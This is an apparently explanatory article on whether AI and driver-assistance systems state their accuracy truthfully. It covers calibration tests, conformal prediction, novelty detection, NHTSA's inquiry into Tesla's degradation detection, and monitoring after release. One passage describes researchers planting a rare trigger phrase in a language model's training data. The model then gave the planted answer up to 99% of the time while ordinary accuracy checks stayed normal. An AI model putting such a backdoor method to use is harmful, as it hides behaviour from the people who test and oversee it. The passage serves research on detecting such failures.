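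Calibration also varies by language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tested eight model families in more than 100 languages. Models trained mainly around English, such as LLaMA3, were well calibrated only in English, while the multilingual Aya models were overconfident in every language. Taking confidence from a model's intermediate layers, instead of only the last one, improved calibration. One method chose the layers separately for each language, and adding temperature scaling to it improved calibration further.

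Some published comparisons between conditions would not pass an exact test. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on prediction-market questions and split the results of the best one, Claude Opus 4.5, into 11 categories. Its accuracy was 78.7% on 47 entertainment questions and 36.4% on 11 cryptocurrency questions. The paper suggests that calibration is worse in fields with more uncertainty or less training data.

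Across all categories, the model got about 153 of 215 questions right, or 71%. If 71% were its true accuracy on cryptocurrency questions, it would get four or fewer right out of 11 about 1.7% of the time. That is above the Bonferroni limit of 0.45% for 11 categories, so this result could be luck. The science and technology category contains only one question.

Low accuracy also doesn't mean poor calibration. On the cryptocurrency questions, the model's Brier score was 0.240, slightly better than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time, so its stated probabilities must have been fairly cautious. In a category called "Mentions", its accuracy was higher (52.6%) but its Brier score was worse (0.357). This is a clearer sign of overconfidence, though it comes from only 19 questions.

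Small samples also limit what corrections can achieve. If engineers replace a stated probability with the success rate in n test cases, the new number has an expected squared error of q(1 − q)/n, where q is the true success rate. The correction helps on average only if this is smaller than the square of the original gap:

q(1 − q) / n < gap²

For the detector at night, 0.21/n must be below 0.04, so six cases are enough. By day, 0.0475/n must be below 0.0025, which takes 20 cases. If the original claim of 90% were 1 percentage point away from the true accuracy, engineers would need around 900 cases before the correction was likely to help.

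*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found evidence of this problem in language models. A correction fitted to one subject sometimes worked better on a second subject than the second subject's own correction. This happened when the second subject's errors were too small to provide a clear signal and the first subject's errors were larger and in the same direction. When the two subjects had very different errors, the second subject's own correction usually worked better. A manufacturer with little night data might therefore borrow a correction from dusk, but only if it has reason to think the detector is overconfident in both.

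Results for multicalibration algorithms are mostly positive. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) found that correcting a trained model generally reduced its multicalibration error, though in some tests the error was already low and there was little to gain. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) report in *MCGrad* that Meta uses their algorithm in hundreds of production models, where it often improves other performance measures as well. This is the company's account of its own method, but use on that scale suggests that the corrections are practical when data are plentiful, which they are not in a test programme with 100 night cases.

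Most of these methods check groups that people have chosen. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) proposes searching for regions where a model is overconfident or underconfident without naming groups beforehand. As with slice discovery, an auditor would have to use fresh cases to confirm any region the search finds.

### What a finite test can guarantee

Conditions can be split more finely until each describes one exact circumstance, such as this pedestrian on this road in this light. No finite data set can guarantee calibration at that level without further assumptions. The exact circumstance has never occurred before, so the only evidence comes from similar cases, which can't rule out a sudden change in accuracy at that point.

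*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) gives a lower bound on the average width of intervals that contain the true chance of success in a new case at least 95% of the time, whatever the relationship between circumstances and success. By this bound, if a detector's true chance of success is 90% in every circumstance, the intervals must span at least 75 percentage points on average, even after a billion test cases.

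More data don't help because two different detectors could produce the same record. One has a 90% chance of success in every circumstance. The other always succeeds in 90% of circumstances and always fails in the rest, with no recognisable pattern to the failures. If no circumstance recurs, nobody can tell the two apart, so the intervals for the success rate in each circumstance often have to reach 0% or 100%. Engineers avoid this problem by assuming that similar circumstances have similar success rates, or by making claims only about named conditions that recur.

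The same limit applies to *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that give a range or a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Suppose the detector also estimates the distance to each pedestrian, and a manufacturer wants ranges that contain the true distance 90% of the time. In the standard method, the manufacturer measures the detector's errors on 99 fresh cases, sorts them by size and takes the 90th smallest. If that error is 3 metres, the detector reports each new distance as its estimate plus or minus 3 metres. The ranges will contain the true distance in at least 90% of cases, on average over possible test sets and new cases, provided the new cases resemble the old ones.

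This guarantee also holds only on average, so the ranges might be right for 95% of day cases but 70% of night cases. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25. They explain that a guarantee for every exact circumstance would require ranges of infinite average length.

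Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker goal, guaranteeing that the ranges are right for 95% of every possible group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A doctor could achieve this by using ranges that are right for 99.5% of all patients. Even if all the errors fell within one group of that size, they would affect only 5% of it. This crude solution makes the ranges very wide, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do meaningfully better. The goal is difficult because it covers every possible group, including arbitrary collections of patients with nothing in common.

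Guarantees become practical once somebody names the groups. If the groups don't overlap, the manufacturer can apply the standard method separately to day and night. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, extended this to overlapping groups. Their method adjusts the width of each range according to all the groups a case belongs to. In its simpler version, the share of correct ranges in a group G is at least 1 − α, where α is now the permitted error rate, and at most

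1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) · P(G))

where n is the number of test cases and P(G) is the group's share of all cases. With 999 test cases, a target of 90% and the groups "day", "night" and "rain", the night ranges will be right between 90% and 91.5% of the time. If the manufacturer adds "wet night", which makes up 4% of cases, the upper limit for that group is 100%. The guarantee of at least 90% still holds, but the method may meet it with ranges that are wider than necessary. A randomised version achieves exactly 90% in every group.

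These guarantees apply to ranges and sets, not directly to a stated chance of success. If the detector has a 70% chance of being right, a prediction set with 90% coverage may have to include both "right" and "wrong". But a range can support a different claim about accuracy in specific conditions, such as "at night, the true distance lies within the stated range at least 90% of the time", and an auditor can check that claim with the exact test.

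The guarantees are also averages over all the test sets the manufacturer might have collected. A manufacturer that calibrates its night ranges on one set of 99 night cases could have a true rate anywhere from about 83% to 95%. The method protects against changes in the mix of named groups, so the night ranges remain valid if the car starts to drive mostly at night, but it gives no such protection for a group that nobody named.

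## Conditions that were never tested or are not recognised

A guarantee for "day", "night" and "rain" does not apply when a car drives into fog. The car's stated accuracy can be wrong there for two reasons. Engineers may never have tested the car in fog, so there is no success rate to report. Or they may have tested it, but the car fails to detect the fog and reports its accuracy for clear air.

A passenger can't tell these failures apart, because in both cases the car may state 98% when it is much less accurate. They need different remedies, though, because a better fog sensor can't supply a success rate that nobody measured, and more test drives in fog don't help a car that classifies foggy air as clear.

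### Estimating accuracy without labels

Engineers often have recordings from a new condition long before anyone has labelled them with the right answers. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a way to estimate accuracy from such recordings, called *average thresholded confidence*. It has three steps:

1. Measure the system's accuracy on labelled cases from a tested condition.
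2. Find a confidence threshold such that the share of those cases above it equals the accuracy.
3. Apply the same threshold to the unlabelled cases. The share above it is the estimated accuracy in the new condition.

Suppose a classifier decides whether roadside objects are people. Engineers have ten labelled cases from clear air, eight of which the classifier got right, and ten unlabelled cases from fog.

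| | Confidence scores, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.72, 0.55 |
| Fog | 0.96, 0.93, 0.90, 0.87, 0.84, 0.83, 0.70, 0.66, 0.58, 0.51 |

Eight of the clear-air scores have to be above the threshold, so it lies between 0.72 and 0.81. Six of the fog scores are above it, which gives an estimated accuracy of 60% in fog. The average of the fog scores is 78%, but the classifier was already overconfident in clear air, where its scores averaged 87%. (In practice, engineers would need far more than ten cases of each kind.)

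The method assumes that the share of scores above the threshold will still match the classifier's accuracy in the new condition. This fails if fog makes the classifier wrong without making it less confident. For example, fog might hide a person, so the classifier reports an empty road with a confidence of 0.97. If this happened in 30 of 100 cases, the method would count all 30 errors as correct answers.

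Objects that a detector fails to detect cause a similar problem, because they have no score. An estimate based on scores could therefore easily fail to show a drop in the share of people found, like the one Mahin and colleagues measured for YOLOv8n at night.

Garg and colleagues reported that their estimates of a classifier's accuracy in a new condition were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods, but they also proved that every such method depends on an assumption about how the new condition differs from the old one. Suppose dark upright shapes in fog are mostly people in one town and mostly posts in another. The recordings from the two towns could look identical, so any such method would give the same estimate for both, even though the classifier's accuracy differed.

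Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) rely on a different assumption in *Agreement-on-the-Line*. Engineers run several neural networks on the same cases and count how often each pair gives the same answer, which requires no labels. Suppose that three networks, A, B and C, agree as follows:

| Pair | Agreement in clear air | Agreement in fog |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 94% | 78% |
| A and C | 90% | 70% |
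| B and C | 88% | 66% |

These points lie on a straight line:

agreement in fog = 2 × agreement in clear air − 110

Baek and colleagues found that when the accuracies of many networks also lie on a line, it is nearly the same line. So if A is 96% accurate on labelled tests in clear air, its estimated accuracy in fog is 2 × 96 − 110 = 82%. The published method first transforms each percentage using the bell curve to bring the points closer to a line, which changes the estimate to 83%.

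Without labels, engineers can check half of the assumption, which is whether the agreement points lie on a line. If the points are scattered, engineers should not trust the estimate. But even if the points lie on a line, accuracy might follow a different one. For example, networks trained on the same clear-weather images may all fail to detect the same people in fog, and they will then agree with one another despite being wrong.

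Two papers give reasons to be cautious about both methods. In *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025) compared several estimators and found that the plain average of the confidence scores often beat more complicated ones, though the best estimator depended heavily on the case. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argued that most leading benchmarks lack the kind of change that would break the straight-line pattern. If so, the pattern has a good record partly because the tests were easy.

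Such an estimate is most useful for deciding what to test first. If the estimates are 60% for fog and 92% for dusk, people should label the fog recordings first. Even a small labelled sample can show that an estimate is wrong. If the estimate for fog had been 82% and the classifier got only 31 of 50 labelled fog cases right, the estimate would almost certainly be too high.

### Novelty detection and the answer "no data"

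A car must detect that it is in an untested condition before it can use an estimate for that condition. *Novelty detection* compares the present case with known cases and flags it if the difference is too large. The office robot built by Burghouts and colleagues did this by measuring the distance between its camera view and the most similar view in its memory. To set a limit, engineers can measure this distance for new cases from tested conditions and choose the value that only 5% of them exceed.

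One unusual image is weak evidence of a new condition, but weather usually lasts for minutes, so the car can check several images. Suppose 5% of images from tested conditions exceed the limit, compared with 60% of images from fog. If the car checks 20 images and needs at least five above the limit, it will raise a false alarm in about 0.3% of checks and almost never miss the fog. This calculation assumes the images are independent. Images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so the car should space them out.

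The conditions a system treats as known have to come from its test record. A car's detector might be trained on thousands of foggy images even though nobody ever measured its accuracy in fog. If the car compared current conditions with the training data, it would classify fog as familiar, and nothing would prompt it to report that its accuracy there is unknown.

Some methods also mistake unfamiliar inputs for familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained models on photographs of common objects, such as dogs and trucks, to estimate how probable an image is. The models gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which were not in their training data, than to the kind of photographs they were trained on. A novelty detector that flagged only improbable images would have accepted the house numbers.

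New conditions aren't always difficult. Fog did not lower YOLO11m's score for cars, but the model's score for trucks at night was close to zero. Both conditions were new to the model, so knowing only that they were new would not have shown which was dangerous.

A car should report "no data" when its novelty detector flags the condition, or when it recognises the condition but has too few test cases on record to support a number. This is strictly accurate, because the exact 95% interval after zero tests runs from 0% to 100%. A car that instead reports its overall accuracy, or its accuracy in the most similar tested condition, relies on an assumption that the rider can't see.

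But a car that always answered "no data" would never make a false claim, so an auditor has to check both how often the car gives a number and whether the numbers are right. If one car states its accuracy on 930 of 1,000 drives and another on only 400, and both are calibrated when they answer, the first is more useful. The auditor should also measure how well each car performed on the drives where it gave no number. If it did just as well there as elsewhere, its limit for novelty is probably too strict.

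### The competence envelope

A more ambitious approach is to map the whole region in which a system can be trusted. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, call this region the *competence envelope*. They describe a system's situation by four stresses: drift (how far new data differ from the training data), scarcity of training data, contamination of the data, and degraded computing resources. If ω stands for one combination of the four, the envelope is

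{ω : C(ω) ≥ 1 − α and F(ω) ≥ 1 − β}

C is the share of conformal prediction sets that contain the right answer. F measures how closely the model's explanation of its answers (the weight it gives to each input) matches a trusted reference. The permitted shortfalls are α and β. The system should decline to answer outside the envelope.

Explanations matter here because of a theorem about two models that are identical except that the second gives weight to an input that is always zero in the test data. Both therefore give the same answers throughout the test, and no measure of accuracy, calibration or coverage can distinguish them. In the demonstration by Shakhovska and colleagues, accuracy fell from 82% to 41% once that input became active.

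They also produced the effect in a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, by planting a rare phrase in its training examples. The model's coverage on ordinary text stayed between 0.88 and 0.90, as before. When they added the phrase to new texts, the model gave the planted answer up to 99% of the time, compared with 39% without the planting.

The theorem applies to what engineers can establish before the new condition appears. Labelled tests with the hidden input switched on would distinguish the two models immediately, so the theorem does not show that accuracy tests are useless. Inspecting the model might reveal that it depends on an input no test has used, but it would not reveal how many pedestrians the model will miss in fog. Inspection also requires a reference that engineers already trust.

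The main experiments used text. One model predicted which of 30,066 Telegram messages about war would be widely forwarded, and another predicted which of 36,642 Reddit posts about the climate would get a strong response. The two checks detected different problems. When the researchers trained the Telegram model on 2,400 messages from January, its coverage fell from 0.93 that month to 0.82 by May, against a target of 0.90. When they cut the training set from 4,000 messages to 300, coverage barely changed, but the explanation moved much further from its reference.

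Shakhovska and colleagues present a drop in coverage as an early warning. Coverage fell to 0.89 in February, before the share of confident but wrong answers rose from 2% to 9%. But they set the envelope's boundary at 0.88, so the February model would still be inside it. Measuring coverage also requires the right answers, so it can't alert a car to a condition that nobody has labelled.

They also offer a monitor that needs no labels. On the Reddit data, its readings had a rank correlation of 0.90 with later errors, and errors fell by 28% when the system declined to answer after a warning. This means errors tended to be more common when the readings were worse. The correlation doesn't give the error rate, so turning a car's readings into a stated accuracy would still require labelled cases. The value of the 28% reduction also depends on how many cases the system declined.

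The most surprising finding concerns combined stresses. Shakhovska and colleagues expected stresses to do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. They tested this by making training data scarce and corrupting some of the labels, using the model

error = e₀ + a · σ + b · ρ + c · σ · ρ

where σ and ρ are the two stresses and c is the extra error from their combination. The estimates of c were −0.03 for both sets of text and +0.03 for a set of breast cancer records, so the effects were close to additive. The paper reports this as a failure of the strongest form of its hypothesis. The envelope still shrinks under combined stress, because one stress can cause the accuracy check to fail and another the explanation check.

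The cancer estimate doesn't show that engineers can add up the separate effects of rain and darkness, because scarce and corrupted training data are very different from headlights reflecting off a wet road. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.13. If both stresses run from 0 to 1, the combination could add as much as 13 percentage points of error.

Under the theory, performance gets worse as stress increases and crosses a single boundary, but cars do not always behave this way. The Mazda CX-5 in Kidd and Spivey's tests braked better with a little extra lighting but much worse with more. Engineers who assumed one boundary might test only the two ends of the range and miss poor performance in the middle. The envelope is useful for organising tests, but it doesn't replace testing the car in a given driving condition.

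### When the car does not notice the fog

Now suppose engineers have tested the car in fog. It is 98% accurate in clear air and 70% accurate in fog, and both figures are correct. Fog occurs in 10% of drives. The car's fog detector misses the fog in a fifth of those drives but never mistakes clear air for fog. For simplicity, each drive includes one encounter with a pedestrian.

In 1,000 drives, 900 are clear and 100 are foggy. The car recognises the fog on 80 drives and reports "clear" on the other 20, as well as on the 900 clear drives. Its accuracy when it reports "clear" is therefore

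(900 × 0.98 + 20 × 0.70) / 920 = 896 / 920 = 97.4%

This is only 0.6 percentage points below the stated 98%, but on each of the 20 drives with missed fog, the stated accuracy is 28 points too high. The average changes little even if the fog detector gets much worse:

| Share of fog missed | Foggy drives reported as "clear" | Accuracy when the car reports "clear" | Accuracy in the missed fog |
|---|---|---|---|
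| None | 0 | 98.0% | – |
| 20% | 20 | 97.4% | 70% |
| 50% | 50 | 96.5% | 70% |
| 100% | 100 | 95.2% | 70% |

An auditor who sorts drives by the car's own reports will struggle to find the error. The auditor would need about 3,600 drives reported as "clear" for an 80% chance of showing that the true accuracy is below 98%. If the auditor instead used a roadside visibility meter to pick out the 20 drives with missed fog, 14 successes would be enough, because a system that was 98% accurate would do that badly in only about two of every million sets of 20 drives.

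The manufacturer could change the claim to "97.4% when the car reports clear air". That would be calibrated over the 920 drives, but it wouldn't help anyone in fog that the car failed to detect. The figure also depends on how common fog is. If 60% of drives on an autumn morning are foggy, the same car is only 91.5% accurate when it reports clear air.

The example also makes the favourable assumption that the car is equally accurate in recognised and missed fog. If the fog detector and the pedestrian detector use the same camera, whatever causes one to miss the fog may also cause the other to miss a pedestrian. Accuracy might be 75% in recognised fog and 50% in missed fog. The average in fog would still be 70%, and accuracy when the car reports "clear" would fall only to 97.0%.

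Making the fog detector more sensitive reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Suppose a new setting detects 95% of foggy drives and labels 10% of clear drives as foggy. The number of missed foggy drives falls from 20 to 5, but the car now reports fog on 185 drives, and 90 of those reports are wrong. Drivers may start to ignore the warnings, and the manufacturer may be tempted to make the detector less sensitive again.

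A system may also recognise a condition too late for its warning to help. If a car is travelling at 30 metres per second and its detector takes five seconds to recognise fog, the car is already 150 metres into the fog when the warning comes. If the driver then needs two seconds to take over, the car covers another 60 metres. Recording this as a successful detection would overstate how well the warning protects the driver, so engineers should count only warnings that arrive early enough to act on.

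### Tesla's degradation detection

Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating a real case of this kind involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced a *degradation detection system*, which is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver.

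NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened an inquiry into about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024, citing four crashes. In each, a Tesla with FSD engaged had driven into reduced visibility caused by conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. At that stage, the alleged problem was that the system failed to "react appropriately" to poor visibility.

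On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the inquiry now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The alleged problem is now that the degradation detection system fails to detect poor visibility and to warn the driver appropriately.

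In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or it alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, with late or missing alerts. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This pattern is to be expected when the same cameras have to detect both the obstacle and the glare that hides it.

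Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023. When NHTSA upgraded the inquiry, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. This does not mean it would have prevented those three, and it would apparently not have affected the other six. Even if the nine were a random sample of such crashes, three out of nine would be consistent with the update potentially affecting anywhere from about 7% to 70% of them.

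A failure rate can't be calculated from the nine crashes, because nobody has published how often FSD drove through fog or glare without crashing. The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents.

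On 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for much of the missing evidence. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) includes requests for:

- the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects, and its accuracy in measuring relative speed, in clear and well-lit conditions, fog, smoke and glare
- the severity of each condition, such as the visibility range or fog density, for which Tesla has figures
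- any conditions of reduced visibility that the system can't recognise
- the time from when an obscuring condition comes into view until the system recognises it, and from then until it alerts the driver
- the numbers of correct detections, false alarms, correct all-clears and misses for two versions of the detection software
- the number of examples of fog, glare and dust in the data used to train and test each version

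With the error counts, the performance figures and data on how often drivers meet each condition, NHTSA could do roughly the same calculation for FSD as the one for an invented car in the fog example. If Tesla has no performance figures for a condition, it must supply comparable test data. If it has no such data either, it must explain how and why it expects performance to differ from ideal conditions. That explanation could be plausible, but it would not be a measurement of accuracy.

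Tesla can't use the system's own alerts to find every unrecognised condition, because such conditions don't trigger any. It would have to check other sources, such as crash reviews, drives where the driver took over, or labelled recordings. The inquiry also leaves out ordinary rain and darkness, on the grounds that a car can deal with them with its wipers and headlights. Even complete answers would therefore not show DARPA's rider how well a car recognises people at night in the rain.

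NHTSA is also looking at how Tesla balanced misses against false alarms. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked why, and requested any studies of whether drivers still recognised the need to intervene. It also asked what Tesla had done to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether this had changed the number of correct detections and misses.

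Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post saying that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla wrote that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions". Neither claim includes a success rate. The letter asks whether each claim is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. It also notes that, according to small print on Tesla's website, FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

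Tesla did not immediately reply to a request for comment on the investigation in March, according to Reuters' *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. In its summary closing the first stage of the inquiry, NHTSA noted that Tesla had announced a "direct photon-counting" capability in April 2025, which Tesla said eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. NHTSA has since asked for the test results and for the hardware and software versions in which the capability is active.

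Tesla argues more broadly that FSD crashes less often than human drivers. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports Tesla's figures of 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, and about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features. Tesla puts the US average at about 699,000 miles, but critics object that this average mixes different definitions of a crash and different kinds of driving.

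These figures combine all conditions, so they don't show how often collisions happen in fog or glare. Suppose 1% of FSD miles are in poor visibility and major collisions are ten times as frequent per mile in those conditions. An overall figure of 5.4 million miles between collisions would then mean about 5.9 million in good visibility but only 590,000 in poor visibility. Human drivers probably also crash more often in fog, so a fair comparison would need their crash rate in fog too.

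Tesla's answers on fog, smoke, glare and unrecognised conditions were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer eight other requests, including those on photon counting, individual crashes and false detections. The answers do not appear to be public, and much of their content may never be. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) says an earlier reply from Tesla has no public version because Tesla asked for all of it to remain confidential. In March 2026, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) sought confidentiality for marked data on eight incidents.

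NHTSA has not ruled on whether the degradation detection system is defective. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October 2026, describes the engineering analysis as still under way.

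## Reporting the claim to users and keeping it current

Tesla's "FSD Degraded" alert warns a driver that the cameras' view is poor, but it doesn't show how much less accurate the car has become. A driver deciding whether to take over needs a success rate and enough detail to judge how far to rely on that rate.

### What a report should contain

A useful report gives the success rate, its interval, the number of trials, the nearest tested condition, the test date and the software version. Take the pedestrian detector that succeeded in 276 of 300 encounters on lit roads and 76 of 100 on unlit ones, all after dark in rain of 2.5 to 7.6 mm/h. Suppose the car is now on an unlit road at night, in rain of 9 mm/h. A bad report of these results would be:

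> Pedestrian detection is 88% accurate in rain.

A good report of the same results would be:

> We have not tested this car in rain as heavy as tonight's (9 mm/h). The nearest conditions we have tested are rain of 2.5 to 7.6 mm/h, after dark, on unlit roads. In those conditions, the car marked 76 of 100 pedestrians at 50 metres or more (95% interval 66% to 84%). This result is for version 4.2, tested from January to March 2026.

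The 88% in the bad report is 12 percentage points too high for an unlit road, even in the rain that engineers tested, and tonight's rain is heavier. The good report doesn't correct for the heavier rain, because nobody knows how much accuracy falls between 7.6 and 9 mm/h, but it shows the driver that the 76% comes from easier conditions. If many encounters took place on the same nights, the report should also give the number of nights and a wider interval.

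Drivers can't read the good report while driving, so the car could instead display "Not tested in rain this heavy. In lighter rain, it marked 3 in 4 pedestrians in time on unlit roads", with the rest in the manual. This message gives a rate, unlike the question mark in Seattle's traffic service, but leaving out the interval is a drawback. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of when people delegate questions to an AI system, cites earlier research in which people made better decisions with an estimate and an interval than with the estimate alone.

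### When to hand over to a human

Suppose a failure costs 100 and a handover to a human costs 5, in any unit. If the system's chance of success is p, continuing costs 100 · (1 − p) on average. The system should continue only if this is less than 5, which means that p must be above 95%. In general, for a failure cost F and a handover cost H, the system should continue when

p > 1 − H / F

If a system states 96% but its true accuracy is 88%, it continues, at an average cost of 12 instead of the 5 it would have paid for a handover. Other errors in the stated accuracy can be harmless:

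| Stated accuracy | True accuracy | Decision | Average cost | Cost of the best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 88% | Continue | 12 | 5 |
| 99% | 96% | Continue | 4 | 4 |
| 93% | 97% | Hand over | 5 | 3 |
| 80% | 90% | Hand over | 5 | 5 |

An error matters here only if the stated and true accuracies are on opposite sides of 95%. The system in the last row is 10 points out but makes the right decision, while the one in the third row is 4 points out and makes the wrong one. The threshold depends on the costs, however, so a claim that is good enough for one user may mislead another. (In the contract experiment with language models, where a success earned as much as a failure lost, the threshold was 50%.)

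A claim of 96% accuracy can also be correct on average and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose the system is 98% accurate by day and 88% accurate at night, and a fifth of its cases occur at night. Suppose also that each error counts as a loss of 100 and each handover as a loss of 5. A user who knows only the overall accuracy of 96% always continues, because the average loss of 4 is less than 5. A user who knows both rates hands over at night, which reduces the average loss to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6.

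The number of trials matters for the same reason. If we start by treating all accuracies as equally likely, a system that succeeded in all 10 of its trials in some condition has a (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 92%, chance of success next time, so it should still hand over. It would need 19 successes in a row to get above 95%.

The calculation so far assumes that the human always succeeds. If a driver who takes over fails 3% of the time, the expected loss from a handover is 5 + 3 = 8, and the threshold falls to 92%. If the alert comes so late that the driver fails half the time, the expected loss is 55, and handing over is better only if the system's accuracy is below 45%. Late alerts, like those in the Tesla crashes, remove most of the benefit of an accurate warning.

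### Whether people decide better with a report

A correct report helps only if people act on it. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested this with 155 online participants. Each had to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal, and could drive it themselves, let it drive itself or abort the mission. Craters ended the mission, and patches of debris could push a self-driving robot off course. Participants started each task with 5 bonus points and lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for an abort and 0.1 for each manual move.

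Before only some of the tasks, the robot reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". The researchers calculated the report from 100 simulated attempts at the task for one group of participants and chose it at random for the other.

Participants failed significantly less often with calculated reports than with none. The paper gives the effect size as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V), but its test statistic and number of tasks imply about 0.15. Aborts were more common when the robot gave a report, so some of the avoided failures may have become unfinished missions. The test also treats all 904 tasks as independent, although each participant did about eight. Like test drives on the same night, these tasks provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones.

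People drove more by hand when the robot reported low confidence, as the researchers had hoped, but they tended to follow the reports whether or not the reports were accurate. Random reports could therefore lead people to take over when the robot would have done well, or to leave it alone when it was about to fail. This is a strong reason to check that the robot's reported confidence is calibrated before showing it to anyone.

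The reports did not significantly increase participants' stated trust in the robot. In *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly*, another 2022 paper on a navigation task, the same researchers reported better performance and increased trust. Neither result shows how people respond to a success rate, because the first study's reports used words, and its scores weighed rewards against losses. The simulations also assumed that the robot would follow its plan, but half of the robot types moved at random half the time, so even their calculated reports were probably too optimistic.

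Several other experiments found no benefit. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes one by Zhang and colleagues in which displaying the AI's confidence did not improve decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. If a system is right in 70% of its low-confidence cases and a person working alone is right in 65% of them, even a perfectly calibrated warning that makes the person take over would lower accuracy on those cases. In other research the paper reviews, hedged wording made people more cautious in general, so they accepted fewer answers, but they were no more accurate and no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

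People may also ignore the number they are shown. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that displayed confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched between their own judgement and the AI's, though the effect of confidence changed substantially with the quality of the AI's explanations.

When people respond to an AI's certainty, they may respond to it more than to the quality of its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), around 200 participants made decisions with an AI system's advice and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Those who got no explanation averaged 5.88 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.68 when it was low. The gap was slightly smaller for correctness, with averages of 5.86 when the advice was correct and 5.70 when it was incorrect. Across all participants, the AI's certainty accounted for about 12% of the relevant variation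 in confidence, and the correctness of its advice accounted for about 3%. These shifts in confidence are small, and they don't show whether people's decisions improved.

One response is to change the number that people see. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) compared uncalibrated confidence, calibrated confidence, and calibrated confidence adjusted using *prospect theory*, which describes how people misjudge probabilities. The adjustment improved people's decisions. In a standard version of the theory, people treat a 95% chance of success as if it were about 79%, so a display might have to show more than 95% for people to treat the chance as 95%.

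This conflicts with calibration. If a car's true rate is 95% but it shows 99% to get the right response from drivers, an auditor who compares the display with outcomes will find it false, and a driver who takes it literally will be overconfident. A safer approach is to show the calibrated rate and have the system recommend whether to take over, using weights agreed in advance for how bad each kind of mistake would be.

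### Monitoring failures after release

A claim that was correct at release can become wrong as roads, weather and sensors change. Engineers therefore need to keep comparing it with outcomes, but repeating the exact test after every case would reject too many correct claims. A *sequential test* avoids this problem by accounting for the repeated checks.

Suppose the claim is 96% accuracy at night, and the engineers want to know if the actual accuracy has fallen to 88%. They keep a score that starts at 1. After each failure they multiply it by 0.12 / 0.04 = 3, because a failure is three times as likely at 88% accuracy as at 96%. After each success they multiply it by 0.88 / 0.96, or about 0.917. They flag the condition if the score reaches 20.

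If the claim is true, the score's expected change is zero, since 0.04 × 3 + 0.96 × 0.917 = 1. A mathematical result known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the score will ever reach 20 to 1 in 20, however long the engineers keep checking. The test flags the condition at any of these points:

| Failures | Flagged if they all occur within the first |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6 cases |
| 4 | 20 cases |
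| 5 | 33 cases |
| 6 | 47 cases |

If accuracy really is 88%, the test needs about 60 cases on average to detect this. With 36 conditions, the engineers could keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% by raising the limit from 20 to 720, but detection would then take about 125 cases.

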